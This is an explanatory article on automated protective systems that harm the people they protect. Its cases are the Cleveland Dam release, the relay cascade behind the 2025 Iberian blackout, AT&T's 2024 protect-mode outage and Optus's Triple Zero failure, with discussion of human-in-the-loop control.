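# Automated protective systems that harm the people they protect, and human intervention at machine speed

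## What is an automated protective system?

The spillway gate of Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, Canada, normally raised and lowered itself as the flow into the reservoir changed. On October 1, 2020, it opened unexpectedly during maintenance and released a surge of water into the river below. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, the river rose from 1.8 to 4 metres and swept at least five people downstream, killing a father and his son.

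An automated protective system is equipment or software that acts by itself to prevent damage, attack or injury. Cities depend on many of them, including relays and circuit breakers on the power grid, software that reroutes phone and data traffic around a broken cable, flood gates, and guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Occasionally the protective action injures people or cuts them off from something they need, and it is often over before anyone can intervene.

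### The protective loop

Nearly all of these systems measure something, compare the measurement with a limit, wait for a set delay in case the reading is a brief fluctuation, and then act. If x(t) is the measured quantity at time t, L the limit and d the delay, the system acts at the first time t at which x has stayed above L throughout the interval from t − d to t. For a quantity that must not fall too low, such as water pressure in a main, x must instead have stayed below L. Engineers choose L and d in advance. Facts that do not change x, such as whether somebody is standing in the river, do not affect whether the system acts.

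The circuit breaker in a household panel is a familiar example. It measures the current in one circuit and disconnects the circuit automatically, or trips, when the current is too high. If a heater and a kettle together draw somewhat more than the wiring can carry, a metal strip inside the breaker warms and bends until it releases a spring, which opens the contacts after some seconds or minutes. A short circuit produces a far larger current, which activates a magnet that opens the contacts within a few hundredths of a second. A false trip occurs when the breaker opens although nothing is wrong, for example because a motor drew a brief surge on starting. In a missed trip, the breaker stays closed during a fault, perhaps because its contacts have welded together, and the wire heats up inside the wall. The condition a system enters when it detects a fault is called its safe state, which for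 the breaker is "off". Being off is safe for the wiring but may not be safe for the household, depending on what was plugged in.

Power engineers call avoiding the two errors "dependability" and "security." NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a primer from the body that writes North American grid standards, defines dependability as the certainty that a relay will operate correctly when there is a fault in its zone, and security as the certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. A relay that trips too late has failed on dependability, and one that trips faster than its designers intended has failed on security.

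Lowering a relay's limit or shortening its delay catches more real faults but also produces more false trips. Adding a second relay does not remove this tradeoff. Suppose each relay misses one real fault in 100 and trips falsely on one harmless disturbance in 100, and that their errors are independent. If either relay can open the breaker, a fault is missed only when both relays miss it, which happens for 1 fault in 10,000, but false trips roughly double to 1 disturbance in 50. If the breaker opens only when both relays agree, these two rates swap. Designers therefore have to decide which error is worse, usually long before a fault or disturbance occurs.

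NERC also separates protection, which disconnects equipment to isolate a fault or prevent damage, from control, which keeps quantities such as voltage within set bounds. By these definitions the Cleveland Dam gate was mostly a control system, since it routinely held the reservoir level or the river flow steady. The two categories overlap even on the grid, where some control systems also disconnect equipment to keep the wider network intact, and the distinction made no difference to the danger faced by people in the river. The broader definition used here covers both.

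### Why designers leave the person out

Some damage is complete within a fraction of a second. A generator on the grid spins in step with all the others, pushed round by its turbine. When a short circuit occurs nearby, the generator can no longer send out its full power, but the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up and its angle δ runs ahead of the rest of the grid. Once a breaker clears the fault, the generator sends out more power than the turbine supplies and the rotor slows again. It stays in step only if it can give back, before a point of no return, all the energy it gained during the fault:

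∫ (P_turbine − P_fault) dδ, from the starting angle to the angle at clearing, must not exceed ∫ (P_after − P_turbine) dδ, from the angle at clearing to the point of no return.

P_fault and P_after are the electrical power that the generator delivers during and after the fault. Every extra millisecond before clearing increases the left side and reduces the right. The longest fault that the system can survive is the critical fault clearing time. Operators check it against a standard value, and *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives 150 milliseconds as an example. The relay, any signalling between substations and the physical opening of the breaker must all fit within those 150 milliseconds, or seven and a half cycles of European mains current, which is too short for a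 person to approve the trip. Some operators also add a fixed margin of 50 milliseconds to the clearing time in their calculations.

Communication networks recover from failures at a similar pace. Sprecher and Farrel (2011), in *MPLS Transport Profile (MPLS-TP) Survivability Framework*, describe how one family of carrier networks recovers from a broken link. If the operator has reserved a spare path, switching to it generally takes tens of milliseconds. If the network has to find spare capacity when the link fails, automated recovery normally takes from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, and it may fail because the capacity may not exist.

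Missile defences have only seconds to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers ten kilometres in 33 seconds and the last two kilometres in under seven. The Phalanx, a short-range gun system on British naval vessels, is designed to respond in that time. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a UK parliamentary committee, it can reportedly track up to six targets at once, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development, but exempts operator-supervised ones that defend crewed platforms and installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided their targets are objects and not people.

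Flood gates are much slower. The Maeslant Barrier near Hook of Holland closes off the waterway to Rotterdam with two gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, the gates close automatically when the forecast puts the water more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres above it near Dordrecht. They then fill with water and sink to the bottom within two hours. A person could easily give the order to close in that time, so the case for automation there presumably rests on reliability instead of speed. Walraven (2019), a presentation from the same agency also titled *Maeslant Barrier*, lists both human error and human ability to correct faults among the inputs to its failure model.

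### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases, common in military writing, describe a person's role in the system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in the Pentagon's directive: semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), operator-supervised autonomous weapons (on the loop) and fully autonomous weapons (out of the loop).

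The directive's definitions are narrower than the slogans. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, so the person is in the loop for the choice of target but may have no say afterwards. For supervised weapons, the US Department of Defense requires a design that lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Supervision therefore depends on the time budget, which is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the point after which intervention no longer helps. If a system runs at machine speed and completes its action before a person could review it, the time budget for stopping that action is effectively zero, and a person watching the screen is on the loop in name only. Even with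 enough time, the watcher has meaningful human control only if people can also understand the system and answer for what it does.

Putting one label on a whole system is also misleading. The household breaker opens without human involvement but stays open until a person closes it. The carrier networks that Sprecher and Farrel describe switch paths automatically when they detect a defect, but an operator can also switch them manually. The Maeslant Barrier closes by itself while a Rijkswaterstaat team monitors the process and takes over if necessary. At Cleveland Dam, staff could normally run the gate either manually or automatically, according to a senior official of the dam's owner in North Shore News' *Spillway gate to remain locked while investigators probe dam tragedy*. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Kelsey Collington and colleagues advise operators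 of power stations and water works to break the system into tasks as far as is practical and judge separately for each task whether more automation makes sense.

### Four routes to harm

Protective systems harm people in four main ways. A system may act on a wrong signal. It may act correctly but harm people to protect equipment. Many correct local actions may add up to a cascade, in which each automatic action creates the conditions for the next. Finally, somebody may configure the system wrongly, or it may fail during maintenance.

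A wrong signal can trigger the system even when the rest of the loop is working. A water-level gauge that sticks at "high" will open a working spillway gate. The wrong signal may also be deliberate. The US Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal) among the possible causes of weapon failure. The usual defence is a second sensor. After an unexpected release in 2002, the owner of Cleveland Dam added redundant measurements of the reservoir level and the gate's position. Redundancy helps as long as the sensors fail separately, but a common-cause failure, in which one fault or wrong signal defeats several supposedly independent parts at once, removes the benefit.

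Harm from a correct action is harder to design away, because the fault lies in what the designers chose to protect. When a grid relay isolates a damaged line, everyone on that line loses power, including a patient on a ventilator at home. Network operators make the same kind of choice openly. Sprecher and Farrel note that priority settings may determine which services the network sacrifices to restore others. Cleveland Dam had a milder version of the problem on ordinary days. In wet seasons its gate moved almost continuously, and the owner had installed alarms for its staff but none to warn the public downstream that the gate was operating.

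A single fault can start a cascade even when every relay works as set. Suppose three parallel power lines supply a city, each carrying 70 units with a limit of 100. Lightning strikes one, and its relay correctly disconnects it. The other two must now carry 105 units each, so their relays disconnect them too, and the city loses all three lines because of a fault on one. A chain of automatic disconnections also spread the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Regulators have tried to prevent such cascades through requirements for relay settings. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved a US rule under which relays must reliably detect faults without limiting how much power the lines can carry or interfering with operators' ability to protect the grid. A higher limit or a longer delay might keep the two surviving lines in service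 at 105 units long enough for operators to reduce the load, but the lines would run hot in the meantime.

The Cleveland Dam release is an example of harm caused by errors of configuration and maintenance. One week after it, Metro Vancouver (2020), the regional authority that owns the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor. According to a timeline from an internal email, which Mackin published on the news site theBreaker, workers had locked the gate out for maintenance. At 1:21 p.m. it re-engaged and moved past its set point, by 1:46 it was fully open, at 1:52 staff began to close it by hand, and by 2:08 it was shut. The case study says the gate began moving later, at about 1:40, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. On either account, the failure did not happen at machine speed, because staff had between 12 and 31 minutes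 before manual closing began. The people in the river, who had no means of stopping the gate, had far less time. One witness estimated that the water rose three metres within three minutes.

In 2001 the gate lowered unexpectedly and trapped four fishermen. As part of the remedy, the owner replaced the gate's mechanical controls with an electronic automated system. After the deaths in 2020, the owner added audible public alarms and an emergency override for the gate.

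Engineers can estimate how likely some of these failures are. The Maeslant Barrier's failure model contains about 9,000 basic events that feed into three outcomes: the barrier does not close, does not hold back the water, or does not re-open. Walraven puts a single pump's probability of failing to start at 8.6 in a million and of failing in each hour of an eight-hour run at 3 in a million, which adds up to roughly 1 in 30,000 per closure. With 60 pumps, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 500 if the failures are independent. Maintenance can make the failures dependent. Walraven gives the example of someone who had overtightened every bolt in a set, a human error that is hard to model.

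None of the four routes requires artificial intelligence. Most of the well-documented cases involve fixed rules, in which an engineer has specified a limit and a delay. This is a judgement based on the accidents that investigators have examined closely, not a count. A UK government concept note by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle (2024) places machines that follow predefined rules at the lowest level of autonomous decision-making, below those that learn from data. In the BCS article, Collington and colleagues report considerable caution among critical infrastructure operators about using machine learning in systems that control physical processes, largely because such software does not always respond to the same input in the same way. This makes it difficult to test to the standard that a safety case requires. A fixed rule is more predictable, and an engineer can read it before an accident happens.

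## How did automatic protection spread the 2025 Iberian blackout?

At 12:32 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the voltage on Spain's main power lines was within its permitted range. By 12:33:24, mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. During those 84 seconds, relays disconnected one group of power plants after another because the voltage they measured exceeded their fixed limits, and each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants that remained. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a media briefing on the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, calls the blackout the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

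### Why losing a power plant can raise the voltage

When power plants disconnected in Spain, the voltage rose instead of falling because of reactive power. The current in a European grid goes back and forth 50 times a second. Anything with a coil in it, such as a motor or a transformer, stores energy in a magnetic field and returns it to the grid twice in every cycle. Capacitors do the same with an electric field, but they store energy while coils return it, so the two can cancel out. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy, which adds up to zero over a full cycle and does no useful work, but affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage, as Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), a working paper for non-specialists.

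A power line does both at once. Its conductors act as a coil, while the gaps between them, and between them and the ground, act as a capacitor. On balance the line produces roughly

Q_line ≈ B·V² − X·I²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants of the line. V hardly changes but I does, so a busy line absorbs reactive power and a quiet one produces it.

Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances. The flow between two places is roughly proportional to the difference in voltage between them and inversely proportional to the distance, so sending a lot of it far would require a larger voltage difference than the grid can tolerate. Equipment near a surplus therefore has to absorb it.

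Spain relied mainly on conventional power plants to absorb reactive power. Their rotating generators have regulators that respond continuously to the voltage. Grid operators could also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power in fixed steps. Wind and solar plants absorbed some too, but Spanish rules required them to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output (a "fixed power factor"), whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that this proportion is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. If such a plant reduces its output by 100 megawatts (MW), it absorbs about 20 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) less, and the voltage rises.

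If a relay disconnects the plant, all of its absorption disappears at once. The lines that carried its output also become quieter, which adds to the surplus. In simplified form, the loss of plant i sets off the relay at plant j if

V_j + s_ij·Q_i > L_j for longer than the delay d_j.

V_j is the voltage at that relay and L_j is its limit. Q_i is the reactive power that plant i was absorbing, and s_ij is the rise in voltage at j for each megavar lost at i. Once plant j also disconnects, Q_j adds to the surplus reactive power and the voltage at every remaining plant moves closer to its limit. Each relay protects its own plant from excess voltage, which can destroy insulation and electronics, but exposes the neighbouring plants to more of it.

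### How the margin shrank before 12:32

Spanish rules allowed grid voltage to rise to a level at or near the point where power plants could disconnect. Elsewhere in Europe, operators keep 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a digest of the panel's final report.

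April 28 was mild and mostly sunny. Wind and solar produced about 70% of Spain's electricity, mainly in the south-west, and the country was exporting about 5,000 MW. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but concluded in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a slide deck on the panel's earlier factual report.

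Operators then reduced the margin further while damping oscillations in the grid. Voltage, frequency and power flows had begun to swing up and down twice in the half hour before the blackout. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol and reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France, switched off some shunt reactors and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. The oscillations died down, but more lines were sharing less power and fewer reactors were absorbing the surplus, so the voltage rose. At 12:32:00 it was still below 420 kV.

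### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

The times below come from the panel's briefing and, where more exact, from Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine that summarised the factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones lose another 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, taking 355 MW with it. |
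| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips. |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses. |

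In the first minute, large plants cut their output by 500 MW, which removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption by Albustami and Taha's estimate. Smaller plants also dropped out, and the panel could not explain why. Rooftop solar probably contributed to the rise in net demand, since data from two inverter manufacturers show rooftop systems switching off as voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems.

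The transformer near Granada connected several wind and solar plants to the main grid. Just before it tripped, the plants were sending out 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage on the transformer's 400 kV main-grid side was 417.9 kV, within limits even by the stricter European standard. The relay that tripped was measuring the other side, at a nominal 220 kV, so an operator watching only the 400 kV reading would have had no reason for alarm.

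Nineteen seconds later, two sets of trips occurred near Badajoz, 0.36 seconds apart. Within another 1.2 seconds, plants as far away as Segovia, north of Madrid, had also tripped. Together with the earlier 208 and 317 MW, these losses came to just over 2,500 MW in 78 seconds, and Portugal had not yet lost any plants.

After 12:33:18 the voltage rose sharply across southern Spain and then in Portugal, and so many plants disconnected that the frequency began to fall. The frequency reflects how fast the generators turn together, and it drops when they supply less power than customers draw. The generators in both countries then fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe, and relays designed to detect that condition disconnected the lines to France.

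That trip worked as intended north of the Pyrenees, where France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear power plant. In Spain and Portugal, the shortage of power kept growing and the frequency fell further. The direct-current link, still on its constant setting, continued to export power from the collapsing grid for another two and a half seconds.

### Which relays tripped too early

Some of these disconnections were within the rules. Spain required plants to stay connected only until the grid voltage passed 435 kV, or 440 kV for plants under the higher requirement. Many of the trips in the last six seconds were presumably allowed for this reason.

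The earlier trips are harder to defend. Bialek points out that plants were tripping while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV. The factual report gives a reading of 435.4 kV for one Badajoz trip, but the panel cautions that the trip itself may have affected the reading. ESIG's slides show final control-room readings of 429.9 to 434.0 kV at the second Badajoz substation. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants' relays had a voltage limit lower than the rules allowed and that other relays had no delay, so in NERC's terms they lacked security.

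In other cases, as at Granada, the relay measured the voltage inside a plant's local network rather than where the plant joined the main grid. Such a relay can respond to a real overvoltage in the local network while the main grid is within limits. ENTSO-E attributes part of the problem to local networks whose voltage control did not suit the wider system.

The share of the lost power due to each of these faults is uncertain. Bialek reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, when the largest of the three losses occurred. The panel recommends that grid operators check every generator's protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same settings contribute to a cascade. It also wants new rules that keep small solar installations connected through short periods of high voltage.

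### Why cutting off customers did not save the grid

Load shedding is an automatic defence against a shortage of generation. When the frequency falls below a set value, relays disconnect parts of the local networks, including customers, so that the remaining plants can supply everyone else. Load shedding began in Spain and Portugal at 12:33:19, and the defence plans also disconnected pumps. The panel found that the schemes performed as the rules required. They could not stop the collapse because overvoltage was causing the shortage and continued to disconnect plants.

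Load shedding also made the overvoltage worse. Cutting off customers disconnects motors that absorb reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded, both of which raise the voltage. ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of causes includes this further loss of absorption by customers, and Bialek says load shedding aggravated the problem. PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* quotes the Spanish energy ministry's earlier view that the scheme may have contributed because it "acted to compensate for the drop in generation rather than to manage the voltage".

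However, the effect was probably not decisive. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Overvoltage was already widespread when the first customers lost power, and Spain lost its lines to France less than three seconds later. According to the final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), more inertia (heavy rotating machinery that slows the fall in frequency) would not have prevented the loss of synchronism either.

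Bialek (2026), in the lecture slides *Iberian blackout*, contrasts the Iberian case with three earlier blackouts in which lines tripped one after another: North America in 2003 (which the slide dates to 2002), Italy in 2003 and Europe in 2006. In such a cascade, as in the earlier example of three parallel lines, cutting demand relieves the surviving lines by reducing their current. In Iberia, reducing the current in the lines raised the voltage. Automatically cutting demand can therefore stop a cascade of line trips but worsen one driven by rising voltage, and a relay that measures only frequency responds the same way to both.

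European procedures paid little attention to short overvoltages. Grid operators' incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report. The overvoltage behind the blackout was therefore too brief to count. The panel now recommends that defence plans respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also recommends that load shedding leave a district connected when its solar panels are supplying power to the grid, because disconnecting it deepens the shortage.

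### Reactors that people had to switch by hand

Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. They then reconnected some, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32, but each reconnection required a decision and a manual command, and they could not connect the rest in time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek. One of the panel's recommendations is that grid operators automate reactor switching.

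Automatic reactors alone might not have been enough. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only the continuous control of generators, direct-current links and fast electronic compensators could have limited the voltage on that timescale. An automatic reactor also needs its own voltage limit and delay. With a limit of 430 kV, for example, it would not have switched on before the first large trip, when the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV. It would have needed a lower limit or a way to respond to how fast the voltage was rising. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The unused reactors might therefore have helped most if they had been in service before the final minute.

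Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed power plants for the incident. It maintained that its own reactors and capacitors had worked correctly, and that such devices could not make up for plants that failed to provide the continuous control required of them. ENTSO-E supports part of this. Spanish rules expected conventional plants to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and some did not. (Bialek reads the 75% as a share of the amount, not of the time.) But ENTSO-E also found that the rules did not specify how plants should behave when the voltage changed quickly, and that plants faced no penalty for falling short. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in who is blamed. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into both the grid operator and the large power companies. Bialek's paper of August 2026 gives no outcome.

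The simplest missing measure was to let wind and solar plants respond to the voltage. Their electronics can do this, and Portugal already required it of plants above 1 MW. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the gap before the blackout and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. Voltage response, like the automatic reactors, is control under NERC's definition. For protection, the panel mostly asks for fewer unnecessary trips.

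Better forecasts of a cascade might also give operators a chance to act before it starts. Albustami and Taha built a program that takes each possible next event, such as the loss of a plant or the switching of a line, and calculates how close it would bring every relay to its limit. In tests on simulated grids, one of which had 2,000 nodes and reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' delay times. It can give a firm answer only where it has good data on the relays and local voltages, and both kinds of data were patchy in Spain. Demand for such tools probably extends beyond Iberia, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also found overvoltage behind a blackout in North Macedonia.

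### What the blackout cost people

More than 50 million people lost power according to Power Magazine, or nearly 60 million, the population of the affected area, according to UKERC's review. Portugal had restored its grid by 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain restored its transmission grid by about 4 a.m., but the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, according to UKERC. Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula.

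Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) attributes eight deaths directly to the blackout. Three members of a family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator indoors to power medical equipment. A woman in Madrid died in a fire started by a candle. In Portugal, a 77-year-old woman died when her ventilator's battery ran out and emergency help came late. The relays had protected generators and transformers from high voltage, but the loss of supply that followed led to these deaths.

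A count of individual cases misses deaths from causes such as delayed treatment. Euro Weekly News cites an estimate of around 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. The estimate is peer-reviewed, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The excess was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, at 94 deaths with an interval of 63 to 125. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a preprint that adjusts for temperature and holidays, estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over the two days after the blackout, with an interval of 28 to 300, and finds no clear excess in Portugal. Both central estimates are far above the count of eight individual cases. The preprint finds the increase mainly among women aged 85 and over, so the two estimates disagree about who was most at risk. Excess-death estimates also cannot show which deaths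 the blackout caused.

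## How can a network's own defences block emergency calls and hospital care?

Unlike the Iberian relays, which each acted on their own reading of the voltage, a phone network can disconnect all its customers with a single automatic response. This happened on February 22, 2024, to AT&T, one of the largest mobile carriers in the United States. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an investigation by the FCC, the US communications regulator, traces the outage to a configuration error. AT&T reversed the error in about two hours, but full recovery took at least twelve hours.

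### AT&T's protect mode

At 2:42 a.m. Central time, during a routine maintenance window, an AT&T employee added a new component to the live network to expand its capacity. Another employee had misconfigured it, and nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. Downstream equipment lacked the controls to contain this kind of error and passed the traffic further into the network. This triggered "protect mode", an automated response meant to keep the error out of other systems. Protect mode cut the towers off from the equipment that processes voice calls and 5G data, and by 2:45 a.m. every phone on the network had lost both services.

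By AT&T's figures, the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. It also prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number. Emergency crews lost service too, because AT&T runs FirstNet, the dedicated US network for police, fire and ambulance services. AT&T restored FirstNet's infrastructure first, by 5:00 a.m., but did not start telling FirstNet users about the outage until 5:53. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General concluded in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024) that the outage had endangered the readiness of first responders across the country.

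Protect mode seems to have worked as AT&T designed it. The FCC places the fault earlier, saying that proper controls on the downstream equipment would have prevented the outage. On a power grid, the equivalent would be a local breaker failing to open, so that a national one opened instead. It is harder to say whether AT&T was right to have protect mode, because the FCC does not estimate how much damage the error would have done if it had spread. Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for other equipment without these controls and added them.

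### Why recovery took so much longer than the repair

The phones were still disconnected after engineers removed the faulty component. A phone has to register with a network before it can get normal service, so that the network can identify the subscriber and route calls to the phone. Registrations are normally spread out because people switch on their phones or travel at different times. After protect mode, every phone tried to register at once. Registering 125 million devices within an hour would require about 35,000 registrations a second. The FCC found that the attempts far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle.

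Overload of this kind can feed on itself, because a phone that fails to register tries again, and rejecting an attempt also takes some work. Suppose the registration system can do C units of work per second, a successful registration takes one unit and a rejected attempt takes a fraction c of a unit. If phones make A attempts per second, and A is at least C, the number that succeed each second is

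S = (C − c·A) / (1 − c).

If C = 10,000 and c = 0.1, all attempts succeed at 10,000 a second. At 50,000, only about 5,600 succeed, and at 100,000 none do, because the system uses all its capacity turning phones away. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can help to block some phones temporarily. AT&T's engineers did something similar when they turned off access to congested systems and rebooted equipment.

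Most subscribers were back on the network by early morning. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., nearly ten hours after the outage began, and some 911 calls continued to fail during the afternoon. The FCC criticises AT&T for setting up protect mode without preparing for the surge of registrations that would follow. A registration system with more capacity would have shortened the outage. Designers can also make each phone wait a random time before retrying, which spreads the attempts over a longer period. Neither measure is easy to add during an outage.

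### How a firewall upgrade in Australia blocked emergency calls

On September 18, 2025, a smaller outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, affected almost only emergency calls. It began during work on a firewall, a device that filters network traffic to keep out intruders. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an executive with experience in transport and infrastructure. The telecommunications association TelSoc has republished the trade newsletter CommsDay's detailed account of her findings.

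Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. The sixteenth was at an exchange in South Australia. Firewalls of this type do not normally need to be isolated from the network during an upgrade, and Nokia had not isolated any of the previous six. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". Isolating a firewall is safe only if engineers first divert its traffic. Optus did not clearly ask for this step in its instructions to Nokia, and Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include it automatically. Nobody noticed the omission in three peer reviews.

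Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway that carried calls for the affected customers. Their phones briefly lost ordinary voice service, then automatically registered on other gateways. Calls to Triple Zero (000), the Australian emergency number, did not switch gateways automatically, because each emergency call required a new registration attempt. With the usual gateway locked, the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, carrier or radio technology.

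Of 605 emergency call attempts, 455 (about 75%) failed, 84 connected by another path within Optus, and 66 connected over a competitor's network. The affected areas were South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

The outage lasted almost 14 hours, so people had time to intervene, whereas AT&T's protect mode acted too fast for anyone to stop it. Nokia had split the work over two nights and locked the gateway a full day before the upgrade was due. According to the review, doing everything in one session would have kept the gateway locked for about six hours. Alerts began within minutes, but staff attributed them to the planned work, and national-level monitoring hid the regional failures. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m. Nokia received the instruction to unlock the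 gateway, and service returned within minutes.

The emergency calls failed because people took the firewall out of service for maintenance without providing another route. The firewall did not misclassify the calls as an attack and block them, as a wrongly set filter might. The Cleveland Dam release was similar, since the danger there also came from work on a protective system rather than from the system's automatic response.

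### Why phones did not switch to another carrier

A phone that cannot reach its own carrier is supposed to place emergency calls over any other network in range, which Australians call "camping on". In September 2025, only 11% of attempts to camp on succeeded. Chisholm, speaking for the communications department, told the Australian parliament in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that the law required these calls to camp on to another network.

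Camping on works best when the home network has disappeared completely, but Optus's towers were still transmitting and ordinary calls were going through. TelSoc (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators that in this "very unusual" partial state some phones kept looking for Optus before they tried another carrier. He called it a problem for the whole industry. Optus has an interest in saying so, but the AT&T outage partly supports his claim. American phones that could not register went into "SOS mode", which normally still allows emergency calls. The FCC found that phones in this mode could reach 911 if they had attached to another carrier's tower, but not if they had attached to one of AT&T's. Many of those AT&T towers broadcast public emergency alerts throughout the outage.

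Optus also had an unusual setting for its emergency inactivity timer, which controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6A phones could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call. A Google software upgrade solved that problem, but Optus kept the short timer to allow faster retries. Other Australian carriers used settings between 150 and 600 seconds. According to passages from the review quoted in the Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, the timer appeared to be the only significant difference in how Optus's network and the others handled emergency calls.

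The shorter timer should have sent phones to an alternative sooner, but it made things worse, probably because the alternatives were slow. In laboratory tests with the 10-second setting, iPhones that received a rejection within that time usually tried a second address and often got through. iPhones that received no answer for 10 to 12 seconds began to search for a 3G network, which they could not find because Australian carriers had shut down 3G in 2024. Some then connected to another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and some never did. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, but even their successful calls frequently took 40 to 60 seconds.

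The delay could last up to a minute, and Schott thought callers were unlikely to hold on when all they heard was silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Some of the 455 calls may therefore have failed because the caller hung up before the phone had finished searching. A carrier cannot fix the delay by changing its timer alone, because the delay also depends on the phone's software.

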